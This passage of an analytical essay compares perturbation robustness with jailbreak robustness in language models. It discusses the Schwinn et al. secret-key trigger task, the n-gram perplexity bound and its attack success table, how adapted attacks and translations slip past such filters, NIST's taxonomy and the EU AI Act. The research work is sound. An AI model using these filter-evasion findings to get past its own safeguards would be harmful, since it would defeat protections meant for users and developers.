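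In 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's models and found that fixed disguises almost always failed but adaptive attacks sometimes worked, which fits both sides of that last dispute. Rando and colleagues had made a version of their argument public by February 2025, before those models came out.

### Smaller problems with known answers

That same month, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar diagnosis and spent more of their paper on remedies. They start from a general definition of robustness. For an input $x$ and a model $f$, it is the largest change in output that a permitted change in input can cause:

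$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

$C(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the input, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how far apart two outputs are.

It looks like both fields could share this definition. For a film review, $C(x)$ contains the texts with the same meaning, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. A classifier is robust on that review if $\delta^*(x)$ is 0.

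The formula does not work for jailbreaks without a change, because $C(x)$ then contains every possible text. Suppose a chat model refuses a request for help with a weapon but answers a request for a soup recipe. The two outputs are very different, so the formula gives the model a bad score for doing what it should. To fix this, $d_{\text{out}}$ would have to measure how harmful the second output is, whatever the first one was. The original request would then no longer matter, and the result would be much the same as the formal jailbreak threat model.

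Schwinn and colleagues see a related problem in existing benchmarks, which mix robustness with alignment. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. But some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, and those models will reproduce it without any attack, so their low scores reflect a design choice. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing each type of harm separately.

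They also propose tasks that need no judge. In one, a developer trains a model to keep a key secret unless the input contains a hidden trigger, and the attacker has to find an input that makes the model reveal the key. A solution is known to exist, and it is easy to check whether the model revealed the key. Carlini and colleagues had tested attacks on problems with known solutions for the same reason.

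Such tasks would replace a check that image researchers rely on. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can swap in a different picture, so the attack should always succeed. If it fails, something is wrong with the test. On chat models, even unlimited automated attacks often fail, so failure there is not evidence of a faulty test.

The best objection is that simple tasks can miss the attacks that matter, as Schwinn and colleagues themselves point out. Image defences that withstood small pixel changes failed when the colours were altered. People, rather than search programs, discovered that very simple rewordings could jailbreak most leading models of the time. A model that reliably withholds its key might still answer a harmful request phrased politely. The key task therefore works well for comparing search methods but poorly for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

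### A bound made of word pairs

Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could invent toy problems for jailbreaks, such as allowing only limited changes to a sentence, but have mostly avoided doing so. However, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit that counts a jailbreak only if it consists of reasonably common pairs of tokens.

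An N-gram is a sequence of $N$ tokens, and here $N$ is 2. Boreiko and colleagues counted the pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability that token $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$ is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the first token occurs, with a small correction so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. For each stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, they calculate

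$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left( \prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})} \right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt is within the bound if every stretch has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text falls below.

Suppose six of the seven pairs each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh, a very strange pair, has a probability of one in a billion. The perplexity is $10^{27/7}$, or about 7,200, and the stretch passes. With two such strange pairs, the perplexity is $10^{33/7}$, or about 51,800, and the stretch fails. So the rule allows an occasional odd word but excludes strings of gibberish.

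The bound has practical advantages over the perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues tested. It does not depend on the model under attack, so it is the same for everyone. Looking up a pair in a table takes almost no computation, and anyone can see which pairs caused a rejection.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models using 300 harmful requests, then adapted each attack to stay within the bound. The table shows average success rates.

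| Attack | Without the bound | Adapted to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| PRS, a random search | 89% | 82% |
| The 2023 gradient attack by Zou and colleagues | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all attempts by the first two attacks in their original form. Once they were adapted to the filter, they still did better than the other three, which were designed to produce readable text. The bound therefore does little to stop an attacker who knows about it.

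This also changes how to read the earlier results on perplexity filters. Jain and colleagues had found it difficult to write prompts that were both effective and probable. In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, the adapted PRS attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time with either a filter based on word pairs or one based on the model's own probabilities. The attack needed about four and a half times as much computing against the filter that used the model's probabilities. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter can look secure just because testers give up too early.

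#### Would a real attacker keep to it?

An attacker has to use common word pairs only if the developer has installed the filter. Without it, the attacker can use gibberish if it works, since a jailbreak prompt does not have to look natural. The table suggests that a skilled attacker can satisfy the filter with little disadvantage.

Many attackers would stay within the bound without knowing about it, because they write ordinary sentences. Some evidence from another field suggests that real attackers prefer simple methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research.

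Other attackers would break the bound by accident. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 37.7% in French and 29.0% in German, compared with 0.3% in English. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. Asking for something harmful in plain Finnish is hardly an exotic attack, yet most such requests would fall outside the definition. The filter would presumably often block harmless questions in Finnish too.

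A stricter threshold would stop more attacks. Having the filter reject 5% of ordinary text instead of 0.1% made it hard to get PRS to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B, but few developers would accept that many false alarms.

Like the bound on images, the word-pair bound makes methods comparable, but it does not keep the right answer the same. It limits how strange a prompt may be, not how much it may differ from an original, and a judge still has to decide whether the reply is harmful. The bound is therefore sensible for comparing attacks in English, but it does not describe what attackers do.

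### A dividing line in software

Perturbation tests also need common definitions, since two studies that both report results for "typos" may have changed the text in quite different ways. The IBM Research software library *perturber* (Tran, 2026) gives each of 68 text changes a fixed name and definition. Except for those that call a language model, each change always produces the same output from the same text and settings. The library includes versions of changes from Brittlebench.

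Each change is labelled in or out of scope for robustness testing. A change is in scope if it is natural, preserves the meaning and could come from a real user. Typos, doubled spaces and paraphrases qualify. Replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet also qualifies, even though fraudsters do it, because the text still reads the same and contains no new instruction. Eight changes are out of scope, mainly because they insert instructions that a person can't see or otherwise alter the task. Developers can still use them to test their defences.

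The label depends on what happens to the text, not on who changed it or why. This helps testers, who can't know a typist's motives. But the rule does not quite separate perturbations from jailbreaks. Hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, and a jailbreak need not hide anything. A paraphrase of a harmful request falls under the rule, and it is also a jailbreak if it gets the model to comply.

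Tran checked the labels by asking a language model whether the original and altered texts had the same meaning. On average, the model classified 67% of in-scope changes and 15% of the others as preserving meaning. Layout changes scored 100% and word-level changes 74%. Some in-scope groups scored low for understandable reasons. For instance, adding an emotional appeal does alter the message.

These figures support the general division but not the individual labels. The test used only six original texts, and the judge wrongly accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that starts "Why did the capital of France". Tran acknowledges that the test shows the method runs but does not verify each change.

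### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wanted to give machine-learning and security researchers a common vocabulary, because the two groups use different terms. They first divide AI systems into predictive ones, which assign labels or numbers, and generative ones, which produce content. They then sort attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve.

A synonym attack on a film-review classifier is an evasion attack. It counts as an integrity violation because the attacker makes a predictive system give wrong outputs. A jailbreak belongs in the generative half, under misuse, a heading that the predictive half lacks. In misuse, the attacker tries to get around restrictions on what the system may produce. This matches the distinction Wei and colleagues draw between making a model commit an error and getting it to use an ability it has.

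The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It therefore counts a misspelling as an evasion attack if someone chose it to fool a classifier, but doesn't cover the same misspelling if a hurried user typed it by mistake. By this definition, much of the NLP work on robustness, including Belinkov and Bisk's study of misspelled words, is not about adversarial machine learning.

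The division is less tidy in practice. The section on evasion of predictive systems uses a chatbot jailbreak to illustrate the difficulties of text. The attacker disguises a forbidden word, and the chatbot gives information that it withholds when the word appears normally. Vassilev and colleagues comment that the two prompts have the same meaning and that the chatbot should have treated them alike. Their comment describes poor perturbation robustness, although the attack belongs under misuse.

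Classifying attacks by type of system causes another overlap, since people also use generative models for predictive tasks such as sentiment analysis. If an attacker changes a word in a film review to make a chat model mislabel its sentiment, the system is generative but the attack is evasion in every other respect.

### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or triage emergency patients, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems. The fifth, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its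 weaknesses. That paragraph names adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

Under the Act, most of what researchers call adversarial robustness is cybersecurity. A typo counts as a robustness issue if it is accidental, but as a cybersecurity issue if an attacker introduces it. Unlike NIST, the EU covers both cases, though it also separates them by cause.

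Jailbreaks fit less easily. They alter a system's outputs, but the person responsible is often an ordinary user who is allowed to use the system, and it is unclear whether such a person counts as an unauthorised third party. General chat models are also not automatically high-risk. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 separately requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing.

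As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 15. The amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it and the other main requirements for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply. Until then, there is no settled way to measure the "appropriate" level of robustness that the Act requires.

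The amendments did not change the wording of Article 15, but they made its separation of robustness from cybersecurity matter more. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, automatically satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A developer would still have to show separately that the system copes with errors, as the robustness part requires.

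A different amendment, which has applied since 2 December 2026, comes closer to a legal standard for jailbreak robustness. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, either if this is the system's purpose or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Recital 12, which explains the ban, lists refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards and states that providers should allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

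The recital does not mention robustness, and its standard is more lenient than the one in jailbreak research. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Under the formal threat model, a system is scored on the most effective prompt, however long it took to find. A provider could therefore comply with the ban and still have a model that a skilled attacker can jailbreak, although the provider must also respond to reported misuse.

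### One name or two

The argument for a single definition is that the two problems overlap. Disguising a harmful request can be both a semantics-preserving change and a jailbreak, as NIST's example shows. If each field had its own name and tests, researchers in each might leave such cases to the other. Guard models need both kinds of test. A common name also makes it easier for researchers to find methods and warnings from the other field, such as the need to test defenses with adaptive attacks.

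A definition broad enough to cover both meanings has little content. The formula from Schwinn and colleagues covers both only if the permitted inputs and the measure of failure change completely between them, and those two choices are most of what a tester needs to know. If the scores share a name, a company could report high accuracy on misspelled questions as evidence of robustness, which would be reasonable under Article 15(4), and a reader could mistake it for evidence that the model resists attack.

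It therefore seems better to give the scores separate names and keep "adversarial robustness" for the broader subject. Naming each score after the property it tests is more useful than dividing them by the attacker's intent alone, as the AI Act does, because a test can't detect intent and the same typo would need two names depending on why it was made. One property is that the answer stays correct, and the other is that the model does not help with something harmful. A disguised harmful request then belongs in the jailbreak score even if the disguise is only a typo, and a misspelled medical question belongs in the correctness score even if someone misspelled it on purpose.
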